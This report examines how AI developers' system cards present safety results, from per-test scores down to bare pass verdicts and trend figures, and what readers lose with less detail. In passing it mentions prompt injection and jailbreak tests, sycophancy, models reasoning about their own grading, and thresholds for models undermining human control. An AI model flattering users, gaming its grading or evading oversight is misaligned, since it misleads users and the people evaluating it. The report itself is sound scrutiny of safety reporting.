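# Pass/fail and trend reporting by safety category in AI system cards, and what is lost without sub-scores

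## What is a system card, and how does a safety result get into it?

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model, describing how it tested the model, the results, the risks it sees and the safeguards it has added. Some developers call it a model card. Cards for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, group safety tests into categories such as self-harm, hate, child safety and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. For each category, the developer may publish a score for every test, a single score for the whole category, or only a verdict, such as that the model passed or did about as well as the previous one. Readers who are given only a verdict can't recover the scores it was based on.

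*System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) lists the readers of system cards as users looking for limits on use, policymakers and civil society groups looking for claims they can assess, safety researchers comparing methods, journalists, and business customers who want assurance. A few outsiders work through each new card at length. For example, the blogger thezvi did so in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* with the card OpenAI published in November 2026.

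### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a one- to two-page record. According to the paper, people discovered systematic errors only after release, often because the errors had harmed them. Commercial face analysis, for example, made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women. The paper recommended that developers "disaggregate" results, or break them down by group (age, gender, skin type), instrument (such as the camera) and environment (such as the lighting). Developers should also report results for combinations, because a model can do well on women and on older people but badly on older women. They should give confidence intervals where possible and test models on challenging cases as well as typical ones.

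The paper included two example cards. The first, for a smile detector, showed that a "smiling" verdict was much more likely to be wrong for older men than for any other group. The second, for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, compared versions 1 and 5 on each identity term. Version 1 did badly on comments containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual", and version 5 was much more even. So one of the first model cards already compared two releases term by term. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card is only as good as the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones.

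The name "system card" came later. Samadi traces it to Meta, which in 2022 used it for public explanations of whole products, starting with Instagram's feed ranking. Meta reasoned that a product contains many models, along with rules and interfaces, that no single model card covers. OpenAI then used the name for the document it released with GPT-4. Current cards still have this wider scope. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has separate parts for training data, internal use of the model, dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

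### From a prompt to a score

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists 0.878 in the row "self-harm (standard)" for the new model, a fast version of the one behind ChatGPT. The number is based on challenging conversations that OpenAI selected from production data, meaning real use of its products. For other tests, OpenAI writes synthetic prompts, partly to cover situations that matter for its policies but rarely occur in real use.

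The model then answers each prompt, and a grader judges the answer. The grader can be a person but is usually another AI model, which OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub*, a web page of test results, calls an autograder. OpenAI's autograder checks whether the answer contains anything the company's policy disallows. The score is the share of graded answers that were acceptable, so 0.878 means the grader accepted about 88 answers in every 100.

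This share is the safe response rate. OpenAI has called it not_unsafe and, more recently, safe completion rate. Anthropic calls it the harmless response rate. In the Claude Opus 4.1 system card, Anthropic reported a rate of 98.76% for that model and 97.27% for Claude Opus 4.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect safe response rate but be useless, so developers also test for over-refusal, which is refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI's metric for this, not_overrefuse, is the share of benign requests the model complied with. aiXamine's *OR Bench* is a similar public test made up of harmless prompts that contain alarming words or themes (for example, a prompt might ask how to kill a computer process). A judge model marks whether each prompt was accepted or refused, and the score is the fraction accepted, overall and for each category.

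The choice of grader, and of the policy it applies, affects the score even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones.

The other choice is what to count. In its standard tests, OpenAI grades only the model's last answer in a conversation. In its longer mental-health tests, where a simulated user keeps the conversation going, it reports the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy. For jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, it applies a stricter rule and counts a success only if the model withstands all *n* attempts. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, independent of the others. It scores 0.99 if each attempt is counted separately, but 0.99¹⁵, or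 about 0.86, if it must withstand all the attempts in a run of fifteen.

Longer tests are meant to catch behavior that a single prompt can miss. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, where a user can reframe a request several times.

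### The levels of detail

In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI reports separate self-harm scores for hard text prompts, prompts that include an image, and long simulated conversations. The last three rows below are this report's own illustration of condensing the results further, using an equal-weight average and an invented pass mark of 0.90.

| Level | Self-harm tests of GPT-5.5 Instant | What the reader no longer has |
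|---|---|---|
| Single response | One answer, with the grader's verdict | Nothing yet |
| Sub-score | 0.878 (text), 0.982 (images), 0.913 (long conversations) | Which prompts failed, and how badly |
| Category result | 0.924 | The differences between the three tests |
| Pass/fail status | "Passed" | The distance from the pass mark |
| Trend figure | "Comparable" to GPT-5.3 Instant | The level of either model and, in a phrase, the size of the change |

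Detail is first lost in grading. If the grader's verdict is only yes or no, an answer with one careless sentence counts the same as an answer with full instructions. Reporting the verdicts as a share then hides which prompts failed. GPT-5.3 Instant, the baseline model, scored 0.884 on the text prompts, and the two models may have failed on nearly the same prompts or on largely different ones. OpenAI has the prompt-by-prompt record, which its test of statistical significance depends on, but the card contains only the shares. Some public tests are published with individual responses, including AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a Stanford page about a set of 100 blunt requests involving severe harms.

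Combining sub-scores into one figure also means weighting them. OpenAI reports that in one set of workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of cases when it had no instructions about asking for confirmation. The table also gives seven sub-rates, from 0.0% for destructive actions to 6.8% for unauthorised transactions. Their unweighted average is 1.8%, so the overall rate is not a simple average, and the table omits the case counts needed to reproduce it.

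A "passed" result doesn't show how a model compares with an earlier one, while "comparable" leaves out how well either model performed, so two poor models can be comparable. For its text prompts, OpenAI defines "comparable" as "not statistically significantly different", which can include both increases and decreases. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the score for non-violent illicit behaviour rose from 0.927 to 0.957 and the score for sexual content involving minors fell from 0.845 to 0.810, and both results count as comparable.

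### Hard prompts and missing filters

OpenAI chose the prompts behind the 0.878 self-harm score for their difficulty. Its earlier, easier tests were saturated, meaning that models scored so near the maximum that the tests no longer separated them. OpenAI replaced them with cases that existing models were not yet handling well, and it states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The score therefore does not mean that the model mishandles one in eight self-harm conversations.

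Developers rarely convert a test result into an estimate for ordinary use. The same card has one example, a test for stereotyped differences between answers to users with typically male and typically female names. OpenAI chose prompts that it considers about ten times harder than normal traffic, so it divides the result by ten before reporting it (0.0101 for GPT-5.5 Instant). It does not adjust the self-harm score this way.

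OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports both prepared tests, which it calls closer to a "worst case", and early measurements of real use from A/B testing, where some users get the new model and others the old. The worst-case conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad answers from past models. In live traffic, bad answers are so rare and the trials so small that the estimates have wide error bars. The two methods can also give opposite results. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its October predecessor in the prepared tests and slightly better in live use, though the live result has low statistical confidence.

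A test can also be harder for one model than for another. For one of the jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, attacker models wrote prompts designed to defeat past GPT models. OpenAI notes that the two older models in the comparison are therefore expected to score lower. Some of the gap between old and new models on such a test comes from which models the prompts were written to defeat.

The deployed product differs from the tested model in another respect. Around the model a developer places filters that block certain outputs, monitors that interrupt conversations, and rules for suspending accounts. OpenAI runs its disallowed-content tests without these system-level safeguards, in order to see what the model does unaided. How much they can matter is visible in the biological safety tests of GPT-5.5 Instant. On the hardest synthetic prompts the model alone gave an acceptable response in 48.1%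 of cases. With the automated monitors switched on, the figure was 92.3%. (Neither is a rate for ordinary use, since OpenAI describes the prompts as highly adversarial.)

Test conditions can vary within a single card. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's answers to under-18s with the protections for that age group in place, and tested its resistance to jailbreaks without the production filters. So readers have to check the conditions for each test.

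### Behaviour and capability

All the scores so far come from tests of behaviour, which measure whether a model answers harmful requests or acts harmfully. System cards also contain tests of dangerous capability, which measure whether the model *could* help someone do serious damage, so a high score on these tests is worrying.

The difference is easy to miss because the vocabulary is the same. In the cyber range tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model tries to attack simulated computer networks. It has 16 trials at each of 13 scenarios, and OpenAI prints PASS if at least one trial succeeds, so a PASS means that the model completed the attack. GPT-5.5 Instant passed ten scenarios, or 76.9%, and the larger GPT-5.5 Thinking passed twelve. An older model, GPT-5.3 Codex, also scored 76.9% but failed a slightly different set of scenarios.

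Developers design capability tests to draw out the most a model can do. OpenAI ran the cyber tests at a higher reasoning effort than users of GPT-5.5 Instant get, and still regards its capability results as a lower bound because better prompting or further training might bring out more. Refusing a harmful request counts as a success in a behaviour test, but in a capability test it can hide what the model is able to do. OpenAI therefore reports two scores on one set of biology questions, one as measured and one that counts every refusal or deliberately limited answer as correct. GPT-5.5 Instant is below the expert baseline of 80% on the first score and just above it on the second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 handles refusals differently, using a "helpful-only" variant of the model, with reduced safety training, to test skill at running covert influence campaigns.

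Developers use capability results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's levels are High and Critical. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The reassuring finding is that a model has not reached a threshold, and this seldom follows from one score. OpenAI considers excellent results on all three of its cyber tests necessary but not sufficient for the High level. When Anthropic decided that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2 either, thezvi agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but asked what kind of higher number would have changed it.

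A threshold verdict affects how important the behaviour scores are. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 Instant as High in biology, the first of its Instant models at that level, which means it assumes the model could give real help to someone making a weapon. The behaviour tests then measure whether the model and its monitors stop a conversation in which someone seeks that help. These tests include the one on which the model alone scored 48.1%.

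## How much detail do the main developers publish?

The amount of detail varies between companies and between documents from the same company. OpenAI usually publishes a score for each type of harm. Anthropic publishes long system cards, plus shorter summaries on its Transparency Hub web page. Google DeepMind's card for one of its smaller Gemini models lists only the change in scores from the previous model, not the scores themselves.

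The table compares four documents from August to October 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update of the models in ChatGPT; OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra; Anthropic's (2026) Transparency Hub summary of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model; and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card. The table covers only behaviour tests, since developers report dangerous capabilities differently.

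| Document | Smallest unit reported | Level or only change | Baseline model shown | Number of prompts | Error margins | Over-refusal reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 August update | Harm type | Level | Four earlier versions | Not in the safety tables | In words ("no statistically significant difference") | No section on it |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Harm type | Level | Mainly GPT-5.6 Sol | For some tests | 95% intervals on one set of jailbreak tests | Yes, as a chart |
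| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 summary | Type of task or setting | Level | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes, for most tests | In words ("within the margin of error") | Yes, as a rate |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Broad category, such as text safety | Only change | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not in the results table | Not in the results table | Yes, described as "low" |

### Scores for each harm type

OpenAI's August card has scores for eight harm types, including hate, gore and self-harm. It shows the two new models beside four earlier versions, so a reader can follow one harm type through a series of releases. The gore score, for example, dropped from 0.812 to 0.604 between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, and two later updates raised it to 0.827. Other tables cover image prompts, long conversations about mental health, and users under 18.

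Models' scores can only be compared within a single card. In the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant card, the self-harm score on text prompts was 0.884 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.878 for GPT-5.5 Instant. In the August card, the row with the same name has 0.846 and 0.844 for those two models. Scores can differ between cards because OpenAI changes its graders and datasets and compares against the latest version of each older model, and because results vary a little between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934 on this test in the August card, a gain of 0.090 over GPT-5.5 Instant's score in the same card. Using GPT-5.5 Instant's score from the earlier card would give a gain of only 0.056.

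The August safety tables don't include the number of prompts, but a reader can sometimes work out a plausible number from the scores. To three decimal places, all six hate scores match fractions of 57 (55/57 is 0.965 and 56/57 is 0.982), and all six extremism scores match fractions of 53. These are the smallest test sizes that fit, although some larger ones fit too. If they are right, a single answer moves the hate score by almost two percentage points. The self-harm test must be much larger, because two of its scores are 0.844 and 0.846, and a gap that small needs more than 300 graded answers.

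The Astra card is more detailed in some ways. OpenAI added 95% confidence intervals to one set of jailbreak tests, and plotted safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. The chart lets readers check whether Astra became safer just by refusing more. OpenAI says Astra improved on both measures compared with GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. The card also has a table for agentic tasks, in which the model uses software tools and the grader judges its actions as well as its final answer.

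OpenAI's format varies between cards. In the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card, the table of disallowed content uses prompts that represent ordinary use, and the figures are estimates for all of the model's output. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of outputs would comply with its harassment policy without any other safeguards. It based this estimate on the mix of conversations people had with the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. Readers can't compare these estimates with the scores on deliberately difficult prompts in OpenAI's other cards.

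Frequent updates also make the record harder to follow. OpenAI first covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, companion models to Astra, in an appendix that it added to the Astra card on September 22. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which lists its safety documents, has a separate October 2026 update for the pair and then an addendum for Luna dated October 29. Luna's history is therefore spread across at least three documents published over about five weeks.

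### Long cards and short summaries

OpenAI's cards are still shorter than Anthropic's. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi called that model's July card "a light read" and complained that it lacked a lot of what Anthropic's cards contain.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub condenses each of those long cards to a fairly detailed summary of a page or two, with section references to the full version. For Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic describes an election test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests. The model responded safely to all the harmful requests and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones, or one in 300. In another test, Anthropic ran 61 prohibited and 61 permitted cyber requests ten times each. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the prohibited requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, up from 88.7%.

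Some summaries give sub-scores within a category. Anthropic reports that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Haiku 5.5 in 7.1% of cases on a prompt injection benchmark. It also reports the rate for each setting, which was 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for tool use and 24.4% for tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. A business that wants the model to fill in web forms would care mostly about the last figure.

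Anthropic also separates results for the bare model, which other companies build on, from results on claude.ai, where the model follows Anthropic's standing instructions. In the test of political even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view less often than Sonnet 5 as a bare model (41.4% against 45.7%) but more often on claude.ai (60.2% against 52.9%).

The summaries' weakness is that they cover different categories for different models. The behaviour part of the Sonnet 5.5 summary covers political even-handedness and honesty, while the Haiku 5.5 summary covers elections and agentic safety. The two models came out within weeks of each other, yet their summaries have no behaviour category in common, although the Haiku summary includes a few agentic scores for Sonnet 5.5 as a comparison. Much of the honesty section in the Sonnet 5.5 summary also has no figures. Anthropic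 writes that Sonnet 5.5 got more factual questions right than Sonnet 5 but also gave "slightly more wrong answers", and readers have to go to the full card to find out how many.

### Changes without scores

Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.7 Flash card contains much less. Its results table has a row for each broad category, with a description and the change from Gemini 3.6 Flash. Text safety worsened by 1.17 percentage points, multilingual safety improved by 0.48 points, and image-to-text safety did not change. Google DeepMind concludes that the two models perform "similarly". The table does not give either model's scores or divide these three categories into separate rows for self-harm, hate or child safety. The figures come from automated tests, and Google notes that they do not include human evaluation or red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

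In October 2026, Google published a 14-page model card for its largest model, Gemini 4 Argon, and the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026). The page counts come from *Gemini 4 Argon* by thezvi, who read the two documents together. The model card states that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", a bare pass/fail status that thezvi did not find reassuring.

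The long report is far more detailed, though it isn't always easier to interpret. According to thezvi, it often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant. thezvi also said it compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always won. thezvi thought this was clearest in the results on sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. If that is right, a full table of scores can be less informative than one fair comparison with a fixed baseline.

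Google says it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching its thresholds for helping with cyberattacks, helping with biological weapons, and evading human oversight. These verdicts on dangerous capabilities describe the strength of the evidence rather than a pass or a failure, so a reader needs the underlying tests to know how close Google thinks the model came to each threshold.

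### xAI, Meta and DeepSeek

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) groups behaviour tests under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. A separate part covers capabilities that could serve harmful ends: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. The behaviour headings are broader than OpenAI's harm types. xAI does define some of its tests more narrowly, however. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the refusal test covers a list of serious crimes, among them making or distributing child sexual abuse material. xAI had already used this test in its Grok 4 card, which is helpful for anyone comparing releases.

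xAI describes its results loosely. In the 2025 card, it wrote that its safeguards curtail "a majority of the risk" and that the model "presents a low risk" overall. A majority could be 51% or 99%, so readers need the test results to know how much risk the safeguards curtail.

Meta's documents for Muse Spark, the model that succeeded Llama 4, are more structured. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* groups them with Anthropic's Claude 4 card as examples of a newer style, in which developers set out thresholds, scorecards, outside evaluations and their release approval process. A scorecard organises the claims, but how detailed it is depends on what Meta puts in each row.

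Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have published less on at least one important topic, biological and chemical risks. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared seven companies' published tests. It recorded more than ten evaluations of these risks for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and "None" for DeepSeek's R1. Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by running the models themselves. For example, Anthropic's chart of prompt injection results includes three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen 3.8 and GLM-5.3.

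### Whether detail has grown since 2025

Google shows the clearest growth in published detail. In 2025, Fortune reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without any safety documentation, and that an AI governance expert found the six-page card it published afterwards "meager". In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised a detailed technical report once per model family. For the next generation, it published the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a separate document on severe risks. FSF stands for Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on dangerous capabilities. Google then published the 217 pages on Argon. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Google says it made the latest expansion because capabilities are advancing quickly and managing the risks "requires greater transparency and accountability to the public".

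Most of the growth visible in the contents list concerns severe risks. The frontier safety part of the Argon report runs from page 13 to past page 90. Google DeepMind spends about a dozen pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about fifteen on harmful manipulation. But the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates to August 2026, still gives only changes for its broad categories of everyday harm. Readers can learn much more from Google about the risk of engineered pathogens than they could in early 2025, but they can't learn much from a Flash model's card about how the model handles self-harm.

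The opening paragraph of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is nearly the same as in the 2025 card, but it no longer includes Google's promise of a technical report. Judging by the cards alone, Google seems to decide each time whether to publish a longer report.

The amount of detail OpenAI publishes varies. Its 2025 card for two reasoning models, *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, concludes that neither model reached OpenAI's High threshold in any category. By July 2026 OpenAI had a model at High in two categories and much more to explain. The full July card, *GPT-5.6*, devotes about eleven pages to cybersecurity capabilities and has separate sections for outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. In August OpenAI published its first dedicated tests for users under 18.

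OpenAI has also stopped publishing some results. The August card includes a prompt injection test called Connectors, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000. A month later, in the Astra card, OpenAI dropped this test and a similar one because recent models had saturated them. On a replacement test, the success rate against indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Replacing the tests was reasonable, but it ended the old series of scores. OpenAI also edited the Astra card after release. On September 9, it removed a chart comparing how often models reason about their own grading, "to reduce confusion", and added examples of the reasoning.

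Anthropic started with more detail. The Future of Life Institute counted sixteen pages on biological and chemical risks in the Claude 4 card and rated the detail as high, compared with moderate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the Claude 4 card's changelog, Anthropic (2025) corrected wrong results for a coding test in September, four weeks after the right ones appeared in the card for the next model. Readers could have spotted the mismatch by comparing the two cards, but only because both gave numbers rather than just "passed".

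### Untested, or tested and unpublished

A missing result can mean that the developer never ran the test, or that it ran the test and did not publish the result. Developers sometimes make clear which. Google says the table in its Gemini 3.7 Flash card gives results for "some of the internal safety evaluations", so there are others that the table leaves out.

OpenAI states in its August card that both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna perform on par with earlier models on prompt injection, but the table has a score only for Sol. OpenAI presumably tested Luna too, but readers have to take the result on trust. After Sol did worse on simulated self-harm conversations, OpenAI checked real use in a live experiment and "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses". It gives no rate or sample size for this result, although the result is the main reason it offers for thinking the regression may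 not affect users.

In other places the developer says that it did not test something. Anthropic used only automated tests to judge whether Haiku 5.5 could help with chemical and biological weapons, and skipped its usual tests with human experts and participants because the model is not among its most capable. It also says that it did not test the three Chinese models on operating a computer through its screen. This was by far the weakest setting for Haiku 5.5, which matters when comparing overall scores in that chart.

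Some system cards don't report safety results for every way people can use the product. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together, and xAI tested the single-agent version unless it states otherwise. OpenAI's August update gave paying users a slider for how much effort the model puts into an answer. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest settings, because most use happens there, and the capability tests at the highest. The card therefore has no harm scores for users who move the slider up.

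DeepSeek's "None" is harder to interpret because the Future of Life Institute worked from what companies had published. DeepSeek may have tested R1 for biological and chemical risks privately, or it may not have tested it at all.

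## What do a pass and a trend tell the reader?

The least detailed safety results are a pass with no score and a change with no starting level. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, published in February 2026, contains both. Google built the model on Gemini 3 Pro, which it had released three months earlier. The card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for many topics, including safety policies and known limitations. The safety results in the newer card take up about four pages.

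### The child safety pass

Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro "satisfied required launch thresholds" in child safety tests run by red teams separate from the teams that develop its models. A launch threshold, as the name implies, is a minimum result that a model needs before Google will release it. Google says expert teams developed these thresholds. The card doesn't include the thresholds, a score, the number of test conversations or a list of the harms tested.

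A reader learns from this that Google tests child safety separately and that the model met a minimum standard, but not by how much. Suppose the threshold were a safe response rate of 95%. A developer could replace a model that scored 99.9% with one that scored 95.1% and report the same result, even though the new model would give 49 times as many unsafe answers.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), along with the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, all report a pass in the same sentence, changing only the model's name. If Google enforces the threshold, readers should expect every released model to pass, because Google wouldn't release one that failed. The pass is therefore evidence that Google has a check in place, but readers can't use it to rank the models that passed.

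### Critical levels and alert thresholds

For dangerous capabilities, Google uses thresholds called critical capability levels (CCLs). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines these as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card has a table of five risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; and misalignment, where a model might undermine human control. The last column reads "not reached" in every row.

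Google defines the levels in words. To reach the cyber CCL, a model must provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". (Uplift is the extra help an attacker gets from the model.) No test score corresponds directly to that definition, so experts have to judge whether a set of results meets it.

Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. It wants the gap between them, which it calls a safety buffer, to be wide enough that no model can go from below the alert threshold to the CCL before the next round of tests. "Alert threshold not reached" is therefore a finding about this model and a forecast that the next few will stay below the CCL. Once a model reaches the alert threshold, Google can no longer rely on that forecast and has to test further.

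According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the cyber alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro then solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from 6 for the 2.5 models. Google gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Google also tested Gemini 3 Pro on 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks, and it finished none of them. Google's conclusion that the model was still below the CCL rests largely on this second result.

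The row for Gemini 3.1 Pro has no counts. Google writes that the model "shows an increase in cyber capabilities" and has reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. It doesn't say whether the model finished any of the 13 complete attacks. For details of its tests, it refers readers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro, which it published before Gemini 3.1 Pro existed. In the August card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind says only that the model reaches the alert threshold but not the CCL, though it promises a separate report. Over nine months, the entry went from two counts to a trend and then to a status alone, while the last column stayed the same.

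In the machine learning row, Google gives a score but not the threshold. The score comes from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take people several hours each. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google used five of the seven tasks, leaving out the two that need internet access. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each task and usually took the best result. It then scaled the scores so that a human-written solution scores 1.

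Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a language model, it cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution. Google describes that score as double the human baseline. If Google again used five tasks and weighted them equally, the other four averaged about 1.09.

Google still places the average below the alert threshold, so the threshold must be higher than 1.27. A model can therefore do clearly better than the human solutions on average without triggering the alert. This is understandable, because one of the two machine learning CCLs requires a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost, and a few well-defined tasks are a small part of that work.

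But Google's reason for choosing RE-Bench was that a model doing poorly on this narrow set of tasks is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. That argument is strongest when scores are low, and an average of 1.27 is not obviously low.

Readers can't tell how close the model came to the alert threshold. Google described Gemini 3 Pro's score as "substantially below" the threshold but dropped the word "substantially" for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the threshold were 1.3, almost any improvement would cross it, whereas a threshold of 2.5 would leave room for five more gains as large as the last one.

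### Which sign means worse

The trend figures are in a separate table on everyday harms. The third column below comes from labels that Google added in later cards.

| Test | Change from Gemini 3 Pro | Better direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +0.10% (non-egregious) | Lower | Slightly worse |
| Multilingual safety | +0.11% (non-egregious) | Lower | Slightly worse |
| Image-to-text safety | −0.33% | Lower | Slightly better |
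| Tone of refusals | +0.02% | Higher | Almost unchanged |
| Unjustified refusals (over-refusal) | −0.08% | Lower | Slightly better |

The February card is easy to misread because Google introduces the figures as an increase or decrease "in performance", which suggests that higher is better. Text safety declined and image safety improved, but someone who took the wording literally would conclude the opposite. The over-refusal row is confusing in a similar way. Its later label is "Lower is better", but Google describes the test as measuring the model's ability to answer borderline prompts while staying safe, which makes a higher number sound better.

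Google marks improvements in green and regressions in red, so readers of the original can tell them apart by colour. They lose that information if they copy the table as plain text or print it in black and white. A footnote explains that a plus means an improvement in tone, but the safety rows have no such note.

The word "non-egregious" beside the two plus signs for text and multilingual safety suggests that those changes were for the worse, since nobody would need to add that an improvement was not egregious. The pattern also holds in other cards. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google attached the word to increases in the multilingual, image and over-refusal rows, but not to a 10.4-point decrease in the text row or to the increase for tone. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, it appears beside a multilingual change of +0.1% and not beside the decreases.

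In the July 2026 card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google labels all three safety rows "Lower is better" and describes a model with decreases in text and multilingual safety as outperforming its predecessor. Unless Google reversed its scale between February and July, a plus sign in the safety rows of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card therefore means a regression. The numbers appear to be rates of policy violations, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publish rates of safe responses.

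The July card also uses "percentage point" in the column heading. In February Google wrote "absolute percentage", which means the same thing but is easier to overlook. A reader who missed "absolute" might take +0.10% to mean that violations rose by a thousandth of their previous number.

### The overall claim and the rows

Google says in its summary that Gemini 3.1 Pro "outperforms Gemini 3.0 Pro across both safety and tone", but two of the three safety rows are regressions. If the three rows count equally, the model improved by 0.04 points on average, and only because of the image row. If the text and multilingual tests have equal weight, the image test needs about a quarter of the total weight for the average to be an improvement. If Google weighted the tests by how people use the model, and most people send text, the overall result could be a tiny regression.

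Differences this small may also be noise, which a later section covers. The rows support "similar" better than "outperforms". Elsewhere on the same page, Google writes that the results were "consistent with" those of Gemini 3 Pro and that human testers found "similar safety performance".

Google's wording also varies from card to card. In the table below, lower numbers are better and all changes are in percentage points.

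| Model | Text | Multilingual | Image | Google's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | "outperforms" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | "outperforms" |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | "outperforms" |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | "performs similarly" |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0.0 | "performs similarly", but multilingual safety "regressed slightly" |

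A 5.45-point improvement in multilingual safety helped Gemini 3.6 Flash "outperform" its predecessor. Two models later, Google DeepMind reported a loss of almost the same size, but called the loss slight and the two models similar. Google also wrote that Gemini 3 Pro "outperformed" despite a 3.1-point regression on images, although the model's large gain on text makes that summary easier to defend. Someone who read only the summaries would see three improvements followed by two releases with little change, and would miss that the largest multilingual gain in the series had almost disappeared. Google prints the regressions, so readers can check the summaries against the rows.

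Google's staff review the answers that the automated grader flags, and they found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives or not egregious. A false positive isn't a violation, so if most of the extra flags were the grader's mistakes, the model may not have become less safe.

The argument would be stronger if Google reported how many answers its staff reviewed and how many were real and serious problems, since "overwhelmingly" leaves room for some. The same sentence appears in the cards for all five models in the table, whether the largest loss was 0.11 points or 5.4. Google also doesn't report checking whether its gains were real. A grader that wrongly flags safe answers can flag fewer of them by chance, which would look like an improvement. If Google discounts losses as grader errors but accepts gains without checking them, its summaries will tend to be too favourable.

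### Two baselines for one number

The column heading in the Gemini 3.1 Pro table lists Gemini 3.0 Pro as the baseline, but the footnote to the tone row describes a positive number as an improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference. According to Google DeepMind, tone improved by 7.9 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.02-point improvement therefore means that tone has hardly changed if the baseline is Gemini 3 Pro, but that nearly all of the earlier gain has been lost if the baseline is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

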